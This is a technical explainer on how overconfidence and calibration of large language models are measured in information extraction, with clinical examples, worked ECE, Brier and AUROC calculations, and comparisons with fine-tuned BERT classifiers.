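# Overconfidence of large language models in information extraction, and how it compares with fine-tuned classifiers

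## Extraction, confidence and calibration

Information extraction is the automatic conversion of free text into structured items such as names, relations, field values or labels. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives filling a relational database as a typical purpose. For years the usual tool was a fine-tuned classifier, a model, usually small, that learns a single extraction task from labelled examples. Large language models, which write text in response to instructions, now do much of the same work without training on the task. Both kinds of system can estimate the probability that an output is correct. A system is overconfident if its estimates are higher than its actual accuracy, and its errors then enter the database with nothing to distinguish them from correct entries.

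Consider an invented line from a clinical note:

> Denies chest pain; father had a heart attack at 52.

Suppose a doctor writes in a clinical note that a patient has no chest pain and that the patient's father had a heart attack. A program that only looked for the names of conditions would wrongly record both for the patient.

### The extraction tasks

Most systems begin by finding entities, the stretches of text that name something of interest, and giving each a type. In news text the types are mostly people, organisations and places. In the 2010 i2b2 competition, which used de-identified hospital notes, they were medical problems, treatments and tests, according to *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives*. The competition also asked for the assertion status of each problem: present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical, or not associated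 with the patient. In the example, "chest pain" and "heart attack" are both problems, but the chest pain is absent and the heart attack is not associated with the patient. Almost any program can find the two phrases, but determining their assertion status is more difficult.

Relation classification takes a pair of entities and names the link between them. The i2b2 labels include "test reveals problem" and "treatment worsens problem". In the example, a designer might label the relation between "father" and "heart attack" as "had", while "father" and "chest pain" have no relation. "No relation" can be by far the most common label. Jurafsky and Martin report that it applies to about 80% of the examples in TACRED, a large hand-labelled collection of sentences from news and the web.

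Field filling means completing the slots of a form with information from a text. A family-history form might have slots for the relative, the condition and the age at onset, which in the example would be "father", "heart attack" and "52". Some slots require inference. For instance, a "first-degree relative" slot takes the value "yes", which has to be inferred from "father" because the word "yes" isn't in the note.

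A system can also label a whole document. In a 2006 i2b2 task, systems sorted patients by smoking status into five classes. *Heart disease risk factors detection from electronic health records* lists these as past smoker, current smoker, smoker, non-smoker and unknown. A note containing only the example line would belong in the "unknown" class.

### What a fine-tuned classifier returns

The usual starting point is BERT, a network that reads a whole text at once and turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. *Masked Language Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes the rest of the machinery. A special marker at the front of the text gets a vector of its own, which stands for the text as a whole. Developers add a small layer on top. It multiplies the vector *h* by a table of weights *W*, with one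 column for each permitted label, and so produces one score per label. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

*y* = softmax(*hW*)

Fine-tuning means learning *W* from labelled examples, usually with small adjustments to BERT itself. For the heart attack in the example, such a classifier might return 0.91 for "not associated with the patient", 0.06 for "present" and 0.03 for the other four labels together. The classifier outputs the 0.91 directly, and it applies to the exact decision the user cares about.

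Entities need a little more work because the program has to find where each one starts and stops. The standard method tags every word as the beginning of an entity, inside an entity, or outside any entity. Each entity type has its own "beginning" and "inside" tags, so *n* types need 2*n* + 1 tags, and the three i2b2 types need seven. In "chest pain", "chest" should be tagged as the beginning of a problem and "pain" as inside one. Each word has its own softmax, so "chest pain" gets two probabilities, and the developer must choose a rule for merging them. Documents, entity pairs and assertion status don't need this step because the classifier gives them one probability per label.

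*Extracting Post-Acute Sequelae of SARS-CoV-2 Infection Symptoms from Clinical Notes* (2025) fine-tuned three biomedical versions of BERT to detect whether notes affirmed or denied symptoms of long COVID, using 4,243 labelled mentions from the i2b2 data and 30 notes of its own. The probabilities from such models can look very decisive. In *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (2025), a tagger marks "femur fracture" as a hip fracture with a score of 0.9996. The score alone cannot show whether the tagger is right 9,996 times in 10,000.

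### What a generative model returns

A large language model generates text one token at a time instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. A later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In the book's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". A model prompted with the clinical note and asked to list each condition with the person who had it might write "heart attack: father" by the same process.

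Every one of those tokens had a probability when the model wrote it. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole output *s* for the input *x*, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, present as the counterpart of a classifier's confidence:

*p*(*s* | *x*) = *p*(*s*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*s*₂ | *s*₁, *x*) × *p*(*s*₃ | *s*₁, *s*₂, *x*) × …

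However, this product measures only how likely the model was to write that exact string. Suppose the model would write "heart attack" with probability 0.4, "myocardial infarction" with 0.3 and "MI" with 0.2. All three record the same fact, so the fact has a probability of 0.9, but the product for "heart attack" is only 0.4. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, list this as one of three obstacles. The second is that training on human feedback, and the settings that govern how the model picks tokens, distort the token probabilities. The third is that the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, so nobody can add up the probabilities of all the correct ones. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, had already raised the first and third.

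In extraction, the product of the token probabilities falls as the output gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.95 each multiply to about 0.60, even if most of them are brackets and field names. A single output may also hold a dozen items, and the product for the whole record doesn't show whether one value, such as "52", is right. Omissions are a worse problem. A tagger that misses "heart attack" has still assigned those words a probability of lying outside any entity, but a generative model that leaves the item out has produced no tokens to score.

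Hu and colleagues point out that evaluators can still estimate a model's confidence by grouping answers that mean the same, asking the model to write a probability, or running it several times and comparing the results. This is easier in extraction than in open conversation, because many fields have one short value that a person can check against the note. If there are few permitted labels, a developer can also compare the probabilities that the model gives to the text of each one, which comes close to what a classifier does.

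People accept the awkwardness because generative models are flexible. The survey by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Large Language Models for Generative Information Extraction*, describes single models that handle entities, relations and events in one format. Classifiers need new labels for each task, and Jurafsky and Martin warn that supervised relation extractors are brittle when the genre of text changes. But in the results that Xu and colleagues collected for GENIA, a set of biomedical texts, the best prompted system scored 64.4 on F1, which penalizes both missed and spurious entities, while fine-tuned generative models scored roughly 75 to 81. The prompted models behind those scores are several generations old. F1 also doesn't measure whether a system's confidence figures are reliable.

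### Confidence, calibration and overconfidence

Confidence here means an estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that a particular output is correct. Hu et al. and Liu et al. distinguish it from uncertainty, which describes how widely a model's probability is spread over all possible answers to a question. Geng et al. treat the two as aspects of the same thing, and much of the literature uses the words interchangeably.

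A system is well calibrated if, at every confidence level, its confidence closely matches the share of its outputs that are correct. For example, about 70% of its outputs with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. The other 30% are wrong, so a well-calibrated system still makes mistakes.

A single extraction cannot show whether a system is well calibrated, and a handful can show very little. *ClinicalBench* (2026) includes a labeller that uses trigger phrases to assign assertion status. Phrases such as "family history of" carry a confidence between 0.85 and 0.95. Physicians judged ten mentions that the labeller had marked as family history and found that nine were right. That fits the stated range, but a labeller with a true success rate of 75% would get at least nine out of ten right about one time in four.

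A model is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than the share of its outputs that are correct. If a model extracts 200 family-history items with an average confidence of 0.95 and 160 of them are correct, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Underconfidence is the reverse, and one model can show both. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested commercial models on tasks of graded difficulty and found them overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest.

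Measured calibration therefore depends on the mix of texts. For example, a system might assign every item a confidence of 0.85 and be right on 98% of items from easy notes and 72% of items from hard ones. On an equal mixture its accuracy is 85%, so it looks perfectly calibrated. At a hospital with mostly hard notes, the same system would be overconfident because its accuracy would fall below 85%.

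### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

A more accurate system need not have better confidence figures:

- System A gets 90 of 100 items right and gives every item a confidence of 0.99.
- System B gets 60 of 100 items right and gives every item a confidence of 0.60.

Although System B is calibrated and System A is overconfident by nine points, few people would want System B, because System A is a much better extractor. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading language models to state their confidence and found a similar mismatch between accuracy and confidence scores. The most accurate model did not have the best confidence score, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a calibrated random baseline. The benchmark's scoring rule, the Brier score, depends both on calibration and on how well confidence separates right answers from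 wrong ones, so a poor score alone does not show which was at fault.

Ranking is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It too can part company with calibration:

- System C gives 0.99 to its 80 correct items and 0.97 to its 20 wrong ones.
- System D gives 0.80 to all 100 of its items, of which 80 are correct.

System C ranks every correct item above every wrong one, although its average confidence of 0.986 is far above its accuracy of 0.80. System D is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every item the same confidence, so no adjustment to its scores can separate the 20 wrong items from the correct ones. System C is easier to repair, because someone with a few labelled examples could learn that a confidence of 0.97 from this system means the item is wrong.

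### Confidence and human review

When information is extracted from a hundred thousand notes, people check only some of the results, and they often use the model's confidence to decide which. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), a study of field extraction from documents, argues that a silently wrong value is more dangerous than a visibly missing one. A relative's heart attack recorded as the patient's own is less likely to prompt someone to check the note than a blank under "family history". The system in that study accepts high-confidence fields automatically and sends the rest to people. In its top confidence band, 99.1% of fields were correct, compared with about 73% overall.

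Choosing well which outputs people check saves a lot of labour. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes a language model that identifies patients' successive courses of treatment, with physicians checking part of its output. The study's method estimates confidence from how often physicians agreed on similar earlier cases. In simulation, it reduced the remaining error to 5% with 46% less review than random checking and 28% less than checking guided by the model's self-reported confidence. These figures imply that self-reported confidence was also useful, since it needed about a quarter less review than random checking. *EviSearch* (2026), which extracts results from clinical trial reports, sends people the table cells on which its component models disagree. Checking 15.6% of cells raised accuracy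 from 91.70% to 95.22%.

*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) reports a smaller check. Reviewers examined the 40 items with the lowest confidence in a set drawn from clinical-trial protocols and upheld the model on 35 (87.5%). They also checked 24 random items from the remainder and upheld all 24. All five errors were among the low-confidence items, as good ranking would predict, but this would happen about one time in twelve even if confidence were unrelated to correctness. Calibration is a separate matter because it depends on the confidence values themselves. If the model's average confidence on those 40 items was 0.6, it was underconfident about them, and if it was 0.97, it was overconfident.

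Whether a hospital needs calibrated scores or only a good ranking depends on how it chooses which items to check. If staff check the 500 least certain items each week, ranking is enough, and System C would work perfectly. If the hospital instead accepts everything scored above 0.95 because it can tolerate one error in twenty, the scores must match actual accuracy. The hospital would then accept all of System C's entries unchecked, and one in five would be wrong.

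## How overconfidence is measured in extraction

Every measure of overconfidence needs a list of items, each with a confidence score and a judgment of whether it is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most benchmarks already supply both, but none of the nine recent model releases they checked included a calibration figure. Extraction is harder to score than a multiple-choice test because evaluators must first decide what counts as an item and when it is correct.

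### What counts as one item

Suppose a tagger reads the line from the clinical note, "Denies chest pain; father had a heart attack at 52", and marks "chest pain" as a problem but misses "heart attack". It has labelled eight of the ten words correctly, so its accuracy over words is 80%. Its precision, the share of returned entities that are correct, is 100%, because the one entity it returned is right. Its recall, the share of entities in the text that it found, is 50%. If the same proportions held over a thousand notes and the average confidence was 0.90 for both words and returned entities, the tagger would be overconfident about the words and underconfident about the entities.

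Evaluators can score correctness by token, span (a stretch of text such as "chest pain"), relation, field or whole document. Larger units are harder to get right because more has to be correct at once. A relation is correct only if both entities and the label between them are correct. A document is correct only if every field is, so a document with five fields, each right 90% of the time with independent errors, is right only 59% of the time. *VERDICT* (P M, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) reports results by field but notes that a business usually decides whether to accept a whole document.

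Most calibration studies of extraction assess only the items a model returns. For fine-tuned taggers, *Boundary Smoothing for Named Entity Recognition* (2022) compares the confidence of predicted entities with their precision. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction*, likewise leave out the many stretches of text for which their model returned nothing. Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Information Extraction Capabilities*, asked ChatGPT for a confidence from 1 to 100 with each prediction. When the items are returned predictions, "accuracy" in a calibration formula means precision, and the formula does not use recall or F1.

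### When an output counts as correct

A matching rule decides whether an output agrees with the reference, the set of answers that annotators prepared. *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025) uses four common rules for entities. Suppose the reference contains "metoprolol succinate" with the label "drug". One system returns "metoprolol" as a drug, and another returns "metoprolol succinate" as a medical problem:

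| Rule | What must agree | "metoprolol" as drug | "metoprolol succinate" as problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | exact text and label | wrong | wrong |
| Exact | exact text | wrong | correct |
| Type | overlapping text and label | correct | wrong |
| Partial | overlapping text | correct | correct |

Prompted models are harder to score than taggers because they usually output only the extracted words, without their positions in the text. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) therefore ignored positions when it compared BERT with large language models. It converted both outputs into pairs of label and text, and matched them within each sentence. Its strict rule required identical labels and identical text after normalization, while its relaxed rule also accepted a pair if one text contained the other. Because pairs hide repeated mentions of the same thing, a supplementary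 evaluation kept the repeats.

The choice of matching rule can change a score substantially. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026), the same open-ended extractions had an average F1 of 20.7 under strict matching, 42.7 under medium and 71.3 under lenient. Scores for the final lists of filtered results changed only from 78.3 to 80.3, because those lists left little room for differences in wording.

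Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *Beyond Exact Match*, compared the effect of changing the matching rule with the effect of changing the model. They used GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract brand, colour, size and material from descriptions of 200 products. Moving from exact to fuzzy matching raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 by 0.121, while the two models' F1 scores differed by only 0.005 under fuzzy matching. Of the outputs that failed exact matching, 23.2% passed fuzzy matching.

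Dwivedi and Soni are too generous in treating those recovered outputs as semantically correct. Their rule looks for one string inside the other and accepts a similarity of at least 80%. It rightly matches "Fiji" with "Fiji Natural Artesian Water". But in a clinical note, it would also match "5 mg" with "15 mg", and "hypertension" with "pulmonary hypertension", a different disease.

Matching rules can also change which system ranks higher. In *Ranked by the Matcher*, Hakim and Song (2026) used eight rules to score ten systems on relations extracted from reports about cyberattacks, and 11 of the 45 pairwise rankings reversed between rules. The F1 of one fixed set of outputs ranged from 0.16 to 0.70 depending on the rule. On 378 items that human reviewers had judged, no mechanical rule agreed with the reviewers more than 71% of the time. Hakim and Song also found that some evaluations pool the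 reference answers from all documents before matching, so an extraction from one report can match an answer from another. This inflated the number of correct outputs by 6.4%.

The rule for judging an extraction correct affects measured calibration, because a looser rule raises accuracy without changing confidence, making the same system look less overconfident. Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that the test of correctness strongly affects the conclusions of calibration experiments. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) left free-form questions out of *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, an early study of calibration in generative models, because they could not reliably score paraphrases of the right answer.

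### Absent values, missed items and faulty references

A form has a fixed set of fields, so evaluators can score the ones a model leaves blank. Dwivedi and Soni's matching rules count a blank field as correct when the reference is also blank. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) instructs a checking model to treat an empty field as an error if it should hold information. Field-level scoring can therefore catch omissions, as long as the system also gives a confidence score for blank fields.

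Clinical forms need an "unknown" value as well as "present" and "absent", because a patient may have a symptom that the note never mentions. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) reports an ECE of only 0.014 for Claude Haiku 4.5 over its claims that a finding was present or absent. That figure does not measure the harm done by gaps in a note. The same study calculated HEART, a risk score for patients with chest pain, from 125 case reports. Filling the gaps with normal values gave the right risk category in only 22% of the reports.

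When a prompted model is asked to list every drug in a text, it gives no confidence score for the drugs it leaves out, so those misses never enter the calibration score. A prompt that makes the model return only the most obvious drugs could therefore improve its calibration score while sharply reducing its recall, so evaluators need to report both. A tagger also assigns probabilities to the words it misses, but these can only help if evaluators score every candidate in the text. Nearly all of those candidates are easy, so they would dominate the score.

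Some outputs have no usable confidence value. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) includes these outputs when it calculates accuracy but excludes them from its calibration measures, so the two figures can cover different sets of items. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing three kinds of confidence on only the 842 questions for which all three were available.

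Reference annotations also have gaps. Wang and colleagues distinguish datasets whose annotators marked every instance of a type from those whose annotators marked only some. In a partly annotated dataset, some drugs may be unmarked. If a model correctly extracts one of them with a confidence of 0.95, an evaluator who assumes the annotation is complete will count the extraction as an overconfident error.

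*From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) shows how much an incomplete reference can lower measured precision. The study extracted hacker groups, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques from long reports, but the reference listed only the main ones in each attack. It had at most two vulnerabilities per report, while GLM-5.3-Flash returned an average of 15.1. Precision on vulnerabilities could not have exceeded about 13%, even if every vulnerability the model returned was in the report.

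Qian had two other language models re-judge a sample of 360 outputs, with a third settling disagreements. By their estimate, 65.6% of the apparent errors were background mentions, 19.9% were relevant entities that the reference left out, and only 1.2% had no support in the text. With the new labels, the calibration error of a confidence score based on repeated runs fell in five of six groups, in one case from 0.62 to 0.38, but the models' stated confidence was still far too high. Accepting known aliases of hacker groups also raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's precision on those names from 0.39 to 0.57.

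### The measures

Suppose a prompted model extracts 100 drugs from a set of notes, with these results:

| Confidence | Drugs extracted | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 68 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |

In the formulas below, *N* is the number of items, *p*ᵢ is the confidence of item *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the item is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

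The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy:

signed gap = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)

The mean confidence is 0.91 and the accuracy is 0.80, so the model is overconfident by 11 percentage points. This signed gap is the most direct measure of overconfidence because it shows the direction of the error, but opposite errors cancel. If half the items had a confidence of 0.9, the other half had 0.5, and 70% of each half were correct, the gap would be zero even though the confidence in each half would be off by 0.2.

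Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents most of this cancelling. Evaluators sort the items into bins of similar confidence, take the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ/*N*) × |conf(*m*) − acc(*m*)|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of items in bin *m*, conf(*m*) is their mean confidence and acc(*m*) is the share that are correct. For the drugs, ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.11. ECE doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident. It also doesn't measure ranking, so System D from the previous section, which gave all its items a confidence of 0.80, has an ECE of zero. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) describes a similar case from earlier experiments, in which recalibration gave nearly every item the same confidence,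 and it counts the occupied bins to detect this.

ECE can never be smaller than the absolute signed gap over the same items. To see why, write the signed gap bin by bin:

signed gap = Σₘ (*n*ₘ/*N*) × (conf(*m*) − acc(*m*))

ECE adds up the absolute values of the same terms, so it is never smaller than the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy. The two are equal if no bins err in opposite directions, which is why both are 0.11 for the drugs. If a model has a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.70, its ECE must be at least 0.25, however the evaluators chose their bins. A smaller published figure must come from different items or contain a mistake.

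The Brier score needs no bins:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A correct drug with a confidence of 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. The score for all 100 drugs is 0.1625, and lower is better. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a system gets its best expected score by giving the true probabilities. To separate calibration from the other things that affect the score, evaluators can group items with the same confidence. The score then splits exactly into three parts:

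Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy within the groups, so a lower value is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies differ from the overall accuracy, and a higher value is better. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate. For the drugs, reliability is 0.0125, resolution is 0.0100 and uncertainty is 0.1600. Most of the Brier score therefore comes from the model's 80% accuracy, and only a little from miscalibration.

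*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* used this split to explain a disagreement between ECE and the Brier score. Only 28% of the answers in its matched set were correct. Recalibrated stated confidence had a better ECE than confidence based on agreement between repeated answers, mostly because it stayed close to the average accuracy. Agreement had about twice the resolution and the best Brier score, 0.1465. A hospital choosing which items to check would be better off using agreement, despite its worse ECE.

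AUROC measures ranking alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(*p*⁺ > *p*⁻) + ½ P(*p*⁺ = *p*⁻)

Here *p*⁺ is the confidence of the correct item and *p*⁻ that of the wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the 80 correct drugs with each of the 20 wrong ones gives 1,600 pairs. The correct drug has higher confidence in 544 of them, and 912 are ties, which each count as half, so AUROC is (544 + 456)/1,600 = 0.625. Ties strongly affect AUROC when a model uses only a few confidence values. AUROC does not depend on the overall level of confidence. Subtracting 0.3 from every score would make the model underconfident but leave AUROC unchanged.

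A risk-coverage curve shows what happens when people accept only the outputs above a threshold *t*:

coverage(*t*) = number of items with *p*ᵢ ≥ *t*, divided by *N*

risk(*t*) = wrong items with *p*ᵢ ≥ *t*, divided by all items with *p*ᵢ ≥ *t*

With a threshold of 0.90, the hospital accepts 80 of the 100 drugs, and 15% of those are wrong. If it accepts everything, 20% are wrong. The curve has only these two points because the model used only two confidence values. It comes closest to the decision a hospital has to make, but it reflects the extractor's accuracy as well as its confidence, since a more accurate extractor has lower risk even if its confidence is random. The curve also doesn't show whether drugs scored 0.95 are right 95% of the time, unless the thresholds are plotted on it.

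Different measures can lead to different conclusions about the same outputs. In Qian's study, confidence from repeated runs had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.21 for vulnerabilities, compared with 0.84 to 0.94 for stated confidence. Its advantage was less consistent on risk-coverage.

Suppose the notes contain 95 drugs. The model found 80 of them, so its recall is 80/95, or about 84%. The missed drugs don't affect any of the figures above, whether there are 15 or 1,500. The matching rule does affect them. If ten of the 20 wrong drugs were near misses, such as "metoprolol" for "metoprolol succinate", a lenient rule would raise accuracy to 0.90 and cut the signed gap from 0.11 to 0.01, even though the model's output would be the same.

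### Easy decisions and the choice of bins

A fine-tuned classifier often scores every candidate phrase in a text, including hundreds that are obviously not drugs. Suppose an evaluator adds 900 such decisions to the example, all correct and all with a confidence of 0.99. The figures change dramatically:

| Measure | 100 extracted drugs | With 900 easy "not a drug" decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | 0.11 | 0.002 |
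| ECE, grouped by exact confidence | 0.11 | 0.020 |
| ECE, ten equal-width bins | 0.11 | 0.004 |
| Brier score | 0.1625 | 0.0163 |
| AUROC | 0.625 | 0.969 |
| Recall of drugs | 80/95 | 80/95 |

The extracted drugs have not changed, and one in five is still wrong, but the 900 easy decisions outnumber them. AUROC rises because nearly all the correct items now have a confidence of 0.99, while the wrong ones still have 0.95 or 0.75. This dilution is realistic, since Wang and colleagues note that nearly all candidates in their data belong to the "nothing here" class. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns more generally that a system that is always highly confident can have a deceptively low ECE if its accuracy is high.

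Calibration comparisons can easily mislead when systems are scored on different sets of decisions. If one team scores a classifier on all 1,000 decisions and another scores a prompted model on the 100 drugs it returned, the classifier will look at least five times better calibrated, even if both systems have the same confidence and accuracy on the drugs.

The two ECE figures in the right-hand column come from the same 1,000 items. When items are grouped by exact confidence, it is 0.10 too high for the drugs at 0.95 and 0.01 too low for the easy decisions at 0.99. Ten equal-width bins put both groups into the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, where the two errors almost cancel, so they add 0.001 to ECE instead of 0.017. Merging bins can lower the ECE of a given set of items but never raise it, by the same argument as for the bound.

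The choice of bins especially affects expected calibration error (ECE) for language models, because their stated confidence clusters at a few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that most of the scores it collected were one of two or three numbers, such as 95 and 100. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changing from 10 bins to 20 altered ECE by up to about 13%. Equal-mass bins, which hold equal numbers of items, are one alternative, but even they can't meaningfully separate a hundred items that all have a confidence of exactly 0.95.

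Sometimes the choice of bins changes the numbers but not the conclusion. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) recalculated one system's ECE under five binning rules and got values from 0.133 to 0.156. Under every rule, two recalibration methods improved on the original confidence and ranked in the same order. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), a study of image classifiers, warns that the ranking of models can depend on the version of ECE. Evaluators should therefore choose the unit and the bins before they compare systems, and use the same ones for all of them, so that they can't pick a version that favours the system they prefer.

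### When correct items are rare

A model that is rarely right can still do well on measures of how good its confidence scores are. P M and colleagues tested a model that marks where on a form each extracted value came from. Without fine-tuning, it found the right place for only 1.9% of the fields in one dataset, yet its confidence scores for the locations it marked had an AUROC of 0.980 and an ECE of 0.006. The scores were low for almost every field, which matched the model's low accuracy, and the system could accept only about 1% of fields without review.

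ECE and AUROC can both look good even when most extracted values are wrong. Suppose a system returns 1,000 values, of which 20 are correct. It gives 40 values a confidence of 0.45, and 18 of those are correct. It gives the other 960 a confidence of 0.002, and two of those are correct. ECE is almost zero because confidence matches accuracy in both groups. AUROC is 0.94 because most wrong values have very low confidence. But no value has even a 50% chance of being correct, so the hospital could not safely accept any of them.

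P M and colleagues always report coverage together with the precision of the accepted items at the same threshold. Reporting both also shows when a confidence score fails to reject anything. *Beyond Logprobs* found that, on invoices, a score based on average token probability had an AUROC of 0.705 but accepted every field at any practical threshold.

### Sampling error

ECE tends to be too high in small samples because chance differences between confidence and accuracy count as errors in either direction. If 20 items each have a confidence of 0.80 and an 80% chance of being correct, the share that is correct will differ from 0.80 by an average of 0.07. A perfectly calibrated system with ten such bins, or 200 items in total, would therefore have an expected ECE of about 0.07. The signed gap doesn't have this bias, since chance differences in opposite directions cancel on average.

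In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times. With 200 items and 15 equal-width bins, the measured calibration error was consistently substantial, even though the true error was zero. Binning can also underestimate calibration error, because overconfident and underconfident items in the same bin cancel out. Using more bins reduces this cancelling but leaves fewer items in each bin, so the best number of bins grows with the sample size.

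Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins gave less biased estimates of calibration error than equal-width bins. They also proposed adding equal-mass bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from one bin to the next. They tested this estimate by using it to choose among three recalibration methods for ten image classifiers. The choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true calibration error in seven cases, compared with three for the standard ECE.

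Evaluators can also put a confidence interval around a calibration figure. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the test items with replacement, recalculates the measure for each one and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of results. The interval shows how much the figure varies by chance, but it does not remove the upward bias in ECE, because every new sample is as small as the original.

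Extraction adds a further complication, because items from the same document tend to be right or wrong together. If a model misreads the layout of a medication list, it may get every drug on the list wrong. A standard approximation for the number of independent items is

effective *N* = *N* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

where *k* is the number of items per document and ρ is the correlation between the errors of items in the same document. If the 100 drugs came from ten notes with ten drugs each, and ρ was 0.3, they would carry about as much information as 27 independent drugs. Treating the drugs as independent gives a 95% interval for the signed gap of roughly 0.03 to 0.19, which points to overconfidence. Allowing for the clustering widens it to about −0.04 to 0.26, which is compatible with perfect calibration.

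Evaluators can account for this in the bootstrap by resampling whole documents instead of single items. Dwivedi and Soni computed their F1 intervals this way, resampling products and keeping each product's four attributes together. In a hospital evaluation, ten more notes would therefore usually add more information than a hundred more drugs from the notes already included.

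## Confidence from token probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, so using the probabilities of an extracted value's tokens takes the least extra computation of any way to estimate confidence in that value. Most values have several tokens, so developers must combine their probabilities into one number.

### Combining the tokens

Suppose a note contains a misspelling that could mean either hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, or hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. A model writes "hydralazine" as three tokens: "hyd" with a probability of 0.98, "ral" with 0.60 and "azine" with 0.99. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the second token, where the main alternative would have led to "hydroxyzine". The table gives the confidence under four common rules. Its last column shows the confidence after adding seven more tokens, each with a probability of 0.99.

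| Rule | Calculation for *n* tokens | "hydralazine" | With seven more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Minimum | smallest *p* | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*) | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic mean | (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n* | 0.86 | 0.95 |

If the model has a 60% chance of choosing the right drug, the product and the minimum of the token probabilities are about right, but both means are much too high. The means rise further as the model adds tokens it is certain of. The seven extra tokens might be a dose and a schedule, which don't make the drug any more likely to be right. A hospital using either mean and accepting everything above 0.9 would reject "hydralazine" alone but accept it with the dose attached.

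The product has the opposite weakness, because it falls as the output gets longer even when no single token is doubtful. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of models that turn questions into database queries, recommends the product for short queries and a length-adjusted average for long ones. Each token's probability already takes the earlier tokens into account, so the product does not assume that tokens are independent, although the paper says it does.

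The geometric mean is a popular compromise. If every token has a probability of 0.95, the geometric mean is 0.95 regardless of the number of tokens, so long and short values can be compared. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) uses it because one improbable token, such as a wrong anatomical modifier, usually means that the whole entity is wrong. Such a token lowers the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean. The difference is slight when "ral" has a probability of 0.60, but if the probability were 0.05, the geometric mean would be 0.36 and the arithmetic mean 0.67.

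The choice hardly matters for very short values. *Native Association* (2026) reads players' shirt numbers, which are only one or two tokens long, from images. It found no material difference between the two means and the minimum.

### Which tokens to count

Structured output contains many brackets, quotation marks and field names, and the model assigns most of them probabilities close to 1. If the seven extra tokens in the table were formatting, averaging over the whole record would again hide the model's uncertainty about the drug. The text-to-SQL study compares a score that weights all tokens equally, including formatting, with one that focuses on table and column names, where a mistake would make the query wrong.

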